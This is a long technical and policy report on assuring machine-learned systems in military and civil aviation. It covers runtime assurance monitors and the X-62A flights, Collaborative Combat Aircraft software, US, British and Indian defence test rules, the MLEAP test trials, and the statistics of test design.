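The agents mostly did what the crews had seen in simulation. But on one flight, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, which left the crew floating in their seats. An odd manoeuvre like this may be a good way to dodge a missile, but a safety assessor has to allow for manoeuvres that no pilot would expect. The participants judged the project by whether skills carried over from simulation to flight, and agreed that they had. The Aviationist (2026) quotes a company statement citing over 100 test points, and reports that engineers corrected code within hours.

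The X-62A's tests have been narrower than real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not use real combat sensors, face uncooperative opponents, or fly missions other than air-to-air. A follow-on DARPA programme is meant to give several agents incomplete information, and the Air Force is converting six more F-16s for larger tests.

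### How runtime assurance works

In a guide for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, divide the design into an untrusted function and the trusted parts around it:

- **Untrusted function:** the complex software that normally flies the aircraft, such as a neural network.
- **Input assurance:** checks that the trusted parts receive valid data.
- **Monitor:** a simpler program that watches for an approaching violation of a safety limit.
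- **Switch:** the logic that disconnects the untrusted function and connects the backup.
- **Backup:** a simple manoeuvre or controller that keeps the aircraft safe, even if it abandons the mission.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. Waiting until the aircraft breaks the limit is too late, so the monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Suppose an agent is diving towards flat ground, and the backup is to pull up. The height the aircraft needs is

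H = v · sin γ · t + (v² / a) · (1 − cos γ)

where v is the speed, γ the dive angle, t the delay before the pull-up takes effect, and a the net acceleration that bends the path upwards. The first term is the height lost during the delay. The second is the height lost while the aircraft follows a circular arc of radius v²/a back to level flight.

At 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, the aircraft descends at 100 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres during a one-second delay. With a net acceleration of 4 g, or about 39 metres per second squared, the pull-up arc has a radius of 1,020 metres, and the aircraft loses another 137 metres. The monitor must therefore act before the aircraft descends below 237 metres. The table shows how this height varies with the aircraft's state for the same one-second delay.

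| Speed | Dive angle | Net acceleration | Lost in delay | Lost in pull-up | Height needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s | 30° | 4 g | 100 m | 137 m | 237 m |
| 250 m/s | 30° | 4 g | 125 m | 213 m | 338 m |
| 200 m/s | 30° | 2 g | 100 m | 273 m | 373 m |
| 200 m/s | 60° | 4 g | 173 m | 510 m | 683 m |

A fixed minimum height would be either too low for steep dives or too high for low flying, so the monitor has to recalculate it constantly. It also has to add a margin for error. If the terrain map could be 30 metres too low and the monitor runs ten times a second, the first case needs up to 40 metres more, or 277 metres in total. An aircraft that is upside down must roll upright first, and would lose another 200 metres if the roll took two seconds. If the margin is too large, however, the monitor would interrupt pilots who are flying low on purpose.

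The monitor works the same way whether the aircraft is diving because of a neural network, a conventional autopilot or an unconscious pilot.

### Protection already in service

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on US fighters applies this logic to human pilots. Flying into the ground has been the leading cause of death in F-16s, partly because hard turns can make pilots black out. The system predicts the aircraft's path over the terrain and warns the pilot of an impending impact. If the pilot does not respond, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and has credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

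Auto GCAS is the best practical evidence for runtime assurance because its saves came in real emergencies that the system had not caused. Measuring its reliability would also require counting the crashes it failed to prevent and the times it took over unnecessarily. Trained pilots seldom dive at the ground, whereas a learned agent might trigger the monitor far more often and in more unusual positions.

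A gentler kind of monitor flew on the X-62A in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's instead of switching abruptly. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from the present state and finds h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. The backup's share of control is then

λ = e^(−βh)

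for positive h, and 1 when no margin is left. The constant β sets how early the backup begins to intervene. With an invented value of 0.02 per metre, the backup's share is 2% at a margin of 200 metres and 37% at 50 metres. If the pilot asks for 1 g at that point and the backup for 5 g, the aircraft gets about 2.5 g.

A human pilot stood in for the AI and tried to break the limits. Over five flights and 14 test points, the system kept the aircraft above a floor of 18,700 feet, below a ceiling of 22,700 feet and out of a forbidden area. Its backup maneuver was a level 180-degree turn. Singletary and colleagues report complete success, though they also show the aircraft exceeding its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The team's safety proof applies to a model of the aircraft that ignores wind and simplifies how quickly the aircraft responds to commands. Near the floor, the aircraft bobbed as control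 passed back and forth.

Such errors were harmless because the floor was so far above the desert, but in the ground-avoidance example they would reduce the safety margin. Fourteen successes are also a small sample. If the trials were independent, the rule of 3/n would still allow a failure rate of about one in five.

### The burden moves to the monitor

The standards body ASTM International publishes a practice for this design, F3269. The 2017 edition covered uncrewed aircraft. According to slides from Collins Aerospace, the goal was a standard detailed enough for the FAA to accept monitors built to it. A later edition, *ASTM F3269-21* (2021), covers aircraft systems with complex functions in general. It requires developers to build the trusted parts to the assurance level set by the safety assessment, and in its architecture the monitor receives only trusted inputs.

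If a crash would be catastrophic, the monitor may therefore need Level A. This is realistic because the ground-avoidance monitor consists of a few equations and a terrain map, engineers can write requirements for it, and DO-178C applies to it without changes. The main attraction of runtime assurance is that it relies on certifying conventional software, which aviation has done for decades, instead of learned software, which nobody has worked out how to certify.

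Specialists differ on how much assurance the untrusted function still needs. In *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes*, Peterson, DeVore and colleagues (2020) presented run-time assurance to NASA as an alternative to the usual development assurance process. Brat and Pai hold that the developer keeps its obligations for a function even when a monitor watches it.

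Simple arithmetic supports Brat and Pai. Suppose the target is one crash per billion hours, and the agent heads for the ground once every ten hours. The monitor and backup must then fail no more than once in 100 million attempts, which nobody could demonstrate by testing. If the agent makes that mistake only once in 10,000 hours, they can fail once in 100,000 attempts. A developer who wants credit for the monitor therefore still has to show that the agent rarely needs it, and has to keep the agent unchanged long enough to measure this.

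Runtime assurance also requires a backup that is safe from every state in which the monitor might activate it. A fighter over flat ground can nearly always pull up, but one flying just below another aircraft may hit it if it pulls up. Landing is harder still, because an aircraft steering along a runway at speed can't stop at once and can't always take off again. On the X-62A, the last step of the backup is a human pilot, which an uncrewed aircraft doesn't have.

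A monitor also cannot prevent a danger it cannot detect. A terrain map, for example, may not include a crane put up last month. MCAS was a protective function, yet it forced two airliners into fatal dives because on each flight it relied on a single false sensor reading. In combat, the worst mistake may not break any flight limit, because an agent can fire at a friendly aircraft while flying at a safe height, speed and load. The training rules cover some of this, but a monitor can enforce them only if it can identify friendly aircraft.

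*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, published by the FAA in June 2026, reports on research from 2021 to 2024. It assesses runtime assurance and contingency management (planning in advance how to respond to failures) as ways of reducing risk. The report still calls for new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and for more research on real-time monitoring. This seems to go further than the FAA's 2024 roadmap, in which the agency expected existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI. It also suggests that the agency's researchers do not think a monitor removes the need to assure the network itself.

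### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets designed to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. Kendall has said the X-62A's success contributed to his decision to go ahead with them. The two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's YFQ-44A, or Fury, which first flew in October 2025.

The Air Force buys the software for these aircraft in two parts. The manufacturer supplies the flight-critical software, which keeps the aircraft stable and within its limits. Another company can supply the mission autonomy software, which determines where the aircraft goes and what it does there. The two parts communicate through a government-owned interface, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, so the Air Force can replace one company's mission software without buying a new aircraft. In early flight tests,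 the YFQ-42A used mission software from Collins Aerospace and the YFQ-44A used Shield AI's.

This separation could help with airworthiness as much as with competition. Suppose the mission software commands a 7 g turn, but the flight software calculates that the aircraft can safely sustain only 5 g at its present weight. The flight software can limit the turn, no matter who wrote the mission software. The evidence for the flight software then remains valid when the mission software changes, as the evidence for the safety trips did on the X-62A.

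That holds only if the flight software checks every command and faults in the mission software cannot spread to it, for instance through a shared processor. It also covers only the limits built into the flight software. A gentle turn may be within the aircraft's limits and still cross the path of the crewed fighter beside it. Preventing that requires either a trusted monitor that tracks the other aircraft's position or mission software that meets the standard for flight-critical software.

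In June 2026 the Air Force cleared the Collaborative Combat Aircraft for production and awarded contracts to both manufacturers, General Atomics and Anduril (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). Ryan (2026), in *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*, reports that six companies were selected for mission autonomy software, while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* mentions a continuing competition among three firms other than the manufacturers. The two figures may refer to different stages or include different companies.

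*Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reported that by the end of July the first Fury built in Ohio had left the production line and General Atomics had begun manufacturing its aircraft. The file name of the article's photograph refers to the YFQ-42A's return to flight testing, which implies an earlier break in its flights, without giving a reason. *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that in September the Air Force was planning for at least 500 aircraft by 2032. On 2 December, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reported that a YFQ-42 had fired an air-to-air missile in an Air Force test.

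Little of this is airworthiness evidence. The Air Force approves its own aircraft and does not have to publish its findings. An outside engineer would want to see the hazard assessment, the hours flown on each version of the mission software, and how often the flight software overrode it. They would also want to know what the aircraft does if it loses contact with its human supervisors. None of this appears to be public. It is also unclear how much of the mission software is machine-learned.

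The assessments may well be thorough but secret. The Air Force can accept more risk than an airline because nobody is on board and it can test over empty ranges. It can accept less when the aircraft fly close to crewed fighters or over towns. The production decision shows that the Air Force was satisfied with the aircraft, but cost and urgency also influence such decisions. The missile test shows that the weapon can leave the internal bay, but not whether the mission software can be trusted to choose a target.

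## Defence rules for testing AI-enabled systems in the United States, Britain and India

The US Air Force does not have to publish its findings about the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, but most of the rules for reaching them are public. Engineers show that the aircraft can fly safely, safety staff identify the remaining risk and get an official to accept it, and testers determine whether the system works in combat conditions. A machine-learned component can go through all three steps without anyone establishing how it behaves across the conditions it will meet.

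### Airworthiness, system safety and testing

The US military services share a set of airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, issued in 2014. The criteria are grouped by engineering discipline, including structures, engines, flight controls and software. Engineers select the criteria that apply to their aircraft and agree with the service's airworthiness authority on how to show that the aircraft meets them. The handbook is not binding by itself, but each service's regulations require an airworthiness approval before flight. The authority can attach restrictions to the approval, such as flying only over an empty range.

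The system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, covers hazards of every kind, including those to people on the ground. Engineers rate each hazard by severity and probability, which together give a risk level. After the designers have reduced the risk as far as they can, the level that remains determines who has to accept it. A programme manager can accept low or medium risks, but serious risks go to a more senior programme executive and high risks to the service's acquisition chief.

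For software, MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with the amount of control the software has. If software acts before a person has time to intervene, and the result could be catastrophic, developers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. Reading a neural network's code reveals little, which is also a problem under DO-178C. If developers leave this work incomplete, the standard classes the software as a high risk, which the acquisition chief may accept. An armed service can therefore fly a learned component that nobody knows how to certify, provided a named official takes responsibility for it, whereas a civil regulator cannot approve an airliner this way.

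| Work | Question | Who decides | Difficulty with a machine-learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Can the aircraft fly safely within its limits? | The service's airworthiness authority | Nobody can trace its learned numbers to requirements |
| System safety | What could cause harm, and is the remaining risk acceptable? | An official whose rank depends on the risk | Code analysis reveals little |
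| Developmental testing | Does the system meet its specification? | The programme, advised by government testers | The specification may not describe every condition |
| Operational testing | Can ordinary troops use it successfully in realistic conditions? | The service's test agency reports, and a central office oversees major programmes | Results from one set of conditions may not hold in another |

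The gap arises, for example, with a neural network that labels vehicles in a drone's images. A wrong label does not make the drone crash, so airworthiness engineers may reasonably ignore the network. Safety staff will list "operator attacks the wrong vehicle" as a hazard, but they need an error rate from the testers, who can measure it only for the places, seasons and vehicles in their trials.

### A drone from plan to fielding

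The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, covers the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems that the department buys. It concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It would therefore not have covered the reinforcement-learning agents that flew the X-62A in dogfights.

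Suppose the Army wants a small reconnaissance drone whose network marks armoured vehicles on an operator's screen. The drone and its figures are invented, but the steps come from the manual. The test plan has to include a "model card", which describes what the network can and cannot do, and a "data card", which describes where its data came from. It must also explain how the team will build four sets of data:

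| Data | Who has them | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | Fitting the network |
| Validation | Developers | Adjusting the design and checking that it learns |
| Test | Developers and testers | Measuring the finished network |
| Independent test | Testers only | Judging how it would perform in operations |

The independent set must not share any examples with the other sets. It must resemble real operations and include familiar conditions, unfamiliar conditions and some faulty inputs. Daedalean never collected even an ordinary test set for its landing system. The manual goes beyond an ordinary test set by withholding the independent set from developers, so they cannot tune the network to it. This protection weakens if testers report scores on the same pictures after every update, but the manual expects the set to grow, which helps.

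The plan must also name its measures, and the manual lists accuracy, precision and recall. Suppose the testers divide their pictures into 10,000 patches of ground, of which 100 contain a vehicle. The network finds 90 of the vehicles and raises 60 false alarms. Its accuracy, the share of patches it labels correctly, is 99.3%, but a network that never reported a vehicle would score 99%. Recall, the share of vehicles it finds, is 90%. Precision, the share of its alarms that are right, is 90 out of 150, or 60%.

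Precision also depends on how common vehicles are. If only one patch in a thousand contains a vehicle in real operations, the same network would find 90 vehicles in 100,000 patches and raise about 605 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 13%, and the operator would soon start ignoring it. This is a good reason for the manual to require operationally representative data. A hundred vehicles are also too few to estimate recall precisely, since it could plausibly be between 83% and 94%. A thousand would narrow the range to between 88% and 92%, if the examples were independent.

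The manual suggests combinatorial testing of operating conditions, which covers interactions between them. If terrain, light, weather and height each have three settings, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen flights are enough to include every pair of settings at least once. These flights could still miss a fault that appears only when three settings occur together, such as snow, dusk and low flight. The test agency has to define how much testing is adequate. The manual suggests kinds of measure, such as how far the test data differ from the training data, but sets no pass mark.

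The testers then evaluate the network inside the drone, because compressing it to fit the drone's processor can change its output. The Department of Defense manual also requires them to assess whether users can predict what the system will do, including outside its expected range, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. Boeing assumed the answers to similar questions about MCAS, but these testers could measure reactions by timing soldiers' responses to real and false alarms. Separate "live fire" testing, which examines how well a system survives attack, must include attempts to fool the network or corrupt its data.

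If the drone carried a weapon and chose its own targets, it would also come under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. With some exceptions, senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before fielding.

### Retesting after an update

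Testing continues after fielding. The programme manager must define in advance what will trigger a new operational test, such as a new sensor, a new data source or a change in the enemy's equipment. Testers must help to detect drift, which occurs when the drone's pictures no longer resemble those it was trained on. They must also support ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version.

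An updated network can score higher overall and still miss objects that the old one found. Suppose the old network found 900 of 1,000 test vehicles and the new one finds 910. The new one could have missed 60 vehicles that the old one found, all of them under camouflage nets, and found 70 that the old one missed. Comparing the two versions picture by picture would show this. The manual recommends a related technique, differential testing, which treats disagreement between similar programs as a sign of a fault. Training is partly random, so even retraining on identical data can produce a different network, and the evidence for the old one doesn't automatically apply to it.

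The draft civil standard allows only frozen models. The manual is more permissive. Under it, testers should record when and how often a model trains, including during the tests, and characterise how its behaviour changes. This suits a military that wants frequent updates, but it takes much more work than testing one fixed product.

### Advice for earlier testing

Two non-binding guidebooks cover developmental testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, published in February 2025, explains that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components and that testers cannot safely generalise from tested cases to untested ones. It advises testers to join projects early, help write testable requirements and supplement trials with mathematical proof. It leaves a full treatment of reinforcement learning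 to a later edition.

The Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* in September 2025. It covers machines that act physically without continuous human control, which would include the reconnaissance drone if it planned its own route. Like the FAA, the department holds that responsibility for safety moves from the user to the designer, but it adds that the developer and the tester share that responsibility. The guidebook's recommended methods include runtime assurance, assurance cases and task-based certification.

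An assurance case is a structured argument, like the one GE's researchers drafted for their runway system. A minimum height, a conventional monitor and tests of the drone's detector might support the claim that it will not descend onto people. After an update, the structure helps the team see which claims depended on the old network.

Task-based certification approves a system for one task at a time, much as an air force clears a pilot for daylight flying before night flying. The drone might first be approved to search open country by day, and later to search towns. Each approval therefore stays close to what the evidence supports. As with an operational design domain, though, something has to detect when the drone has left its approved task, such as when the weather changes mid-search.

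### Cuts to the operational test office

The manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office in 1983, after problems including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam, to check independently whether weapons work. For programmes on its oversight list, the office reviews and approves test plans and any departure from the manual.

On 27 May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) promised savings of more than $300 million a year. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes Hegseth as arguing that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Civilian posts fell from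 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30.

The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats. Breaking Defense gives 173 as the number before 90 removals, but the letter's version seems more likely, since removing 90 from 265 leaves about 173. On the letter's figures, the office went from 2.5 programmes per filled civilian post to 5.8 per remaining post. This comparison is rough because it counts administrators but not military staff.

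*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they now had more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. Ending a support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months. These warnings come largely from people whose office had just lost most of its staff, and the published summary identifies no weapon that reached troops with a defect the old office would have caught. But the loss of staff is documented, and such defects might take years to appear.

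Faster buying routes add to the problem. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" route, which skips some traditional steps. Test staff feared the services could use this route to avoid operational tests.

The manual survived the cuts. In July 2026 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, still included it without amendment in *DoW Issuances*, its official list of publications. A programme that leaves the oversight list still has to follow the manual, but the central office no longer approves its test plan. By the end of July 2026 the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, and *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that members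 of Congress had demanded an explanation. Those reports were the most likely public source of evidence that testers had applied the manual to a real system.

### Policy on speed

The autonomous weapons directive is also changing. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The update was still pending in July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions, partly because some weapons able to operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of the doctrine for their use.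 Testing such a weapon only in its semi-autonomous mode would leave its fully autonomous mode unexamined.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum that he was worried a rapid rewrite might shorten testing. Congress was considering its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes detailed provisions in the Senate's draft defence bill and a House version that left more to the Pentagon.

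Other decisions that autumn favoured speed. In September, Hegseth announced a command for autonomous warfare, which *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) links to an acquisition system too slow for the technology. In November, he issued guidance meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The office that oversees responsible military use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

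Critics of the cuts tend to underrate the case for speed. Each service already has its own operational test agency, so the central office is a second layer of checking. A network that spends two years in testing may be obsolete when it reaches the troops, and leaving them without a working defence against drones also leads to deaths. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, accepts part of this argument. It recommends broader test safety policies for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because losing an uncrewed aircraft does not put lives at risk the way losing a crewed one does.

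But the programme office wants its product to succeed, and the service that needs it may be impatient, so someone with less at stake should judge the results. At the study's launch, Jack Shanahan, the department's first AI chief, warned that racing China to field AI could lead to inadequate testing, and that the military would then discover the failures in combat, where opponents would be trying to cause them (*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

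Many of the changes that would speed up testing also require more testers. CNAS wants testers and operators to work with developers from the start, contracts that disclose which parts of a system use AI, and shared simulation tools so that each programme does not build its own. It also warns that unfamiliar tactics learned in training can hinder a system's adoption. The X-62A's crew encountered such a tactic when an agent turned left by banking right. In December 2025 GAO urged the department to involve testers earlier and to test repeatedly during development. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. Releasing a new network every few weeks increases retesting, and cutting the people who oversee it seems a poor way to speed it up. It would be better to automate the routine comparisons and reserve independent testers for the changes most likely to matter.

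### Britain and India

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. Its first part is a directive, so ministry staff must follow it, and suppliers are bound by it through their contracts. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams must assess ethical and technical risks, and more serious risks need approval from more senior people. JSP 936 covers every military use of AI, and existing safety rules still apply.

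The Military Aviation Authority sets those rules for aircraft. Britain set it up in 2010, after a Nimrod patrol aircraft exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its regulations are binding and require a safety case for each aircraft type, whereas the American guidebook only recommends an assurance case. The authority certifies the design, the operating service signs a separate release to service, and a senior commander is personally accountable for the risk to life.

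The Nimrod also had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2009 that the people preparing it had missed the dangers because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An assurance case for a neural network could fail in the same way, particularly if its reviewers know less about machine learning than its writers.

India's armed forces launched a framework for Evaluating Trustworthy AI in October 2024. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency, developed it around five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework gives developers and evaluators criteria, but it is guidance, not an airworthiness rule. An aircraft still needs clearance from the Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification (CEMILAC), which applies its own technical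 requirements, and a separate directorate checks production quality.

| Country | What is binding | Who signs | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Service airworthiness regulations and Manual 5000.101; the guidebooks are advice | The service's airworthiness authority for flight, and a risk-acceptance official for hazards | X-62A flights, but no published test under the manual |
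| Britain | JSP 936 Part 1 and the Military Aviation Authority's regulations | The authority for the design, and the operating service for release | Certification of the uncrewed Protector aircraft in 2025 |
| India | CEMILAC's airworthiness requirements; the AI framework is guidance | CEMILAC for the design | Clearance of the Tejas fighter in 2019 |

The British and Indian examples show that both countries' airworthiness bodies can handle complex aircraft with conventional software. Neither country appears to have published an approval of a machine-learned flight function, or a full evaluation of a system under its AI rules. In India, CEMILAC's independence is also open to question, because it belongs to DRDO, which develops many of the systems CEMILAC judges.

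## Test laboratories: the MLEAP project and what a laboratory must contain

A regulator with few machine-learning specialists, or a military authority that is not independent enough of the developer, can ask an outside laboratory to measure a system. The laboratory first needs methods that work. The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) tested candidate methods on three aviation systems from May 2022 to May 2024. EASA managed the project and the European Union funded it, with a budget of €1,457,400 according to EASA's summary sheet, *Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP)*.

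The partners were Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus; LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory; and Numalis, a small company that makes software for verifying neural networks. They looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives for learning assurance. Their final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), gives their views and does not bind the agency. Airbus supplied two of the three systems and Numalis tried out its own software, so MLEAP was more a trial of methods than an independent assessment.

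### Three systems against their targets

The first system transcribes radio exchanges between pilots and air traffic controllers. Its target was a word error rate of at most 10% in any accent. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If "descend to flight level eight zero" is transcribed as "descend flight level nine zero", there are two errors in six words, or 33%. The measure counts the harmless omission of "to" and the dangerous error in altitude equally.

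Airbus's model, trained on recordings from French airports, had an error rate of 11.43% on other recordings from the same collection and 91.05% on a public collection with Czech, Slovak, German, French and Australian speakers. The partners blame unfamiliar accents, unknown airport and airline names, and different recording equipment. Accent is probably not the main cause, because on a third collection the model did as badly with Swiss-French speakers (90%) as with German ones (91%). Two larger models, further trained on the Airbus recordings, got about 15% of words wrong on those recordings and 29–30% on the public collection, but no model met the target.

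The second system looks for dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy. Airbus had only 28 training photographs of lightning strikes, and the network found seven of the 11 strikes in the test set. With so few test strikes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 89%. A newer network was right 99% of the time when it reported a strike, but it found only five of 13. The partners acknowledged the misses but wrote that it achieved the target. That conclusion is hard to accept because overlooking damage is the worst error an inspection aid can make.

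The third system, a set of 45 ACAS Xu networks, did much better, largely because the networks were trained on a complete table of correct answers.

### Which methods worked

The partners found no tool that directly measures whether data are complete or representative. Most tools measure something related, such as variety, and the partners advise combining several. One method compares each group's share of the data with its share of the real population. Women made half of the controllers' recordings but hold about a fifth of controller jobs worldwide, so the data failed this test. Yet the extra recordings may well help the model understand women, so the goals of representative and complete data conflict here too.

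The same method went wrong on ACAS Xu. The experimenters classed any distance above 2,000 feet as safe, which put 95% of the data in that class. They recognised that their classes were wrong. Two aircraft approaching each other at the highest speeds in the table would cover 2,000 feet in less than a second. A laboratory therefore needs aviation specialists as well as statisticians.

Theoretical guarantees of generalisation worked only for the ACAS Xu networks, where the limits on the gap between measured and true average error ranged from 0.008 to 0.1 after training. One limit for the dent detector was about 220,000 before training and 4,600 afterwards, both too large to be useful. The partners estimate that usable limits would require more than a billion training examples. For large networks, a laboratory has to measure errors on new data instead.

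Formal verification also worked best on ACAS Xu. In 2017, Katz and colleagues had proved one property for only 41 of the 45 networks. A newer program, nnenum, proved it for all 45 and found a counterexample to another property, on which the earlier program had run out of time. On the dent detector, Numalis's software proved that changing pixel values by one step would not alter any of 105 detections. Only 61 of those detections were correct, so the proof also showed that the incorrect ones would not change. For larger changes, the calculated limits were too loose to use. In ordinary tests, performance dropped sharply when photographs were blurred or brightened.

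The table combines these results with the recommendations of Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary.

| Property to check | Methods judged usable | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complete and representative data | Several measures together, interpreted by specialists | Few methods suit speech |
| Generalisation | Theoretical limits for small networks, measured errors for large ones | Measured errors hold only for similar data |
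| Stable training | Retraining on different parts of the data | Computing time |
| Stable answers to small input changes | Statistical tests and formal verification | Proofs for large networks cover only small regions |
| Robustness in rare conditions | Statistical tests, plus dangerous scenarios devised by specialists | Nobody can list every rare condition |

Retraining one speech model on the project's server would have taken an estimated 2,000 days because the model did not fit in the graphics card's memory. The partners warn that an auditor might need access to the applicant's computers to check whether training is stable.

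### What has been built on MLEAP

*Artificial Intelligence*, EASA's announcement of the final report, says that early findings had gone into the 2024 concept paper. EASA expected the remaining findings to support its AI rules and its work with the committee writing ED-324/ARP6983. The partners had presented interim results to that committee in June 2023, according to the EASA project page.

It is hard to trace how much of MLEAP's work went into either text. In 2026 Stefani and colleagues still objected that EASA gave no precise method for judging whether data cover the operational design domain, so MLEAP does not seem to have settled that question. The project produced a report and a development process but no permanent laboratory.

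### Test data the developer has not seen

The speech results show why a laboratory needs its own test data. Airbus held back a tenth of its recordings for testing, as is usual, but the result was wrong by a factor of eight for speakers and airports elsewhere. A laboratory should collect its data separately, at other places and with other equipment, and keep the data from developers, as the Pentagon's test manual requires for its independent set.

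The amount of test data needed depends on the claim. Suppose a camera system must detect at least 99% of runways, and the laboratory wants 95% confidence. If the true rate were only 99%, the chance of n detections in a row would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the system must detect 299 runways out of 299. A test that allows a few misses requires more trials but is less likely to fail a good system.

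| Misses allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 99.9% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

The trials must be independent, so the laboratory would need about 299 separate approaches, on many runways and in varied weather, rather than 299 frames from one video.

Reusing a test set weakens the result. A system with a true rate of exactly 99% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test by luck. If a developer submits 20 versions that are no better, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The laboratory can bring this back to 5% by requiring 597 detections without a miss. This limit holds for up to 20 attempts on the same cases, provided the laboratory reports only "pass" or "fail".

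Telling the developer which cases the system missed damages the test much more. A system that detects 90% of runways would miss about 30 of the 299. After the developer trains it on those 30, it might score 299 out of 299 and still miss a tenth of other runways. A laboratory that reveals missed cases to help developers fix faults should therefore replace them, which makes new data a running cost.

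### Simulators, hardware and flight

Nobody can fly every dangerous scenario, so a laboratory also needs a simulator. ActuIA, a French trade publication, notes that a simulation necessarily simplifies reality, which forces a compromise between covering many situations and representing each one well. The laboratory has to measure how much accuracy this simplification loses by flying some scenarios and reproducing them in the simulator.

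Suppose it does this for 100 approaches. The system finds the runway in 99 of the simulated approaches and 96 of the real ones. In four cases it succeeds only in the simulator, and in one case only in flight. The estimated gap is three percentage points, but with so few pairs it could plausibly be as large as seven. Even if the system found the runway in 99% of a million more simulated approaches, the laboratory could claim a detection rate of only about 92% for real flight. Improving that claim would take more paired flights, not more simulation. The measured gap also applies only to the kinds of approach that the laboratory has flown. The US Department of Defense guidebook on testing AI calls for a continuous digital record of the tests needed to validate simulation models and accredit them (approve them for a stated use).

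The next step is to connect the aircraft's actual computer to the simulator, an arrangement called hardware in the loop. The simulator feeds the computer artificial sensor signals, and the computer's commands change what happens next in the simulation. This can expose errors from compressing a network and delays that tests on recorded data would miss. Airbus ruled out one speech model partly because it could not finish transcribing a sentence before the next one began. MLEAP ran its tests on a server and did not try any of the three systems on flight hardware.

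Finally, the laboratory needs access to test aircraft and must keep records that an authority can audit. The records should identify the exact network, test data, simulator version and hardware used for each result. They should also include failed and abandoned runs, so that the authority can tell whether a perfect score came from the first attempt or the twentieth.

### Existing facilities

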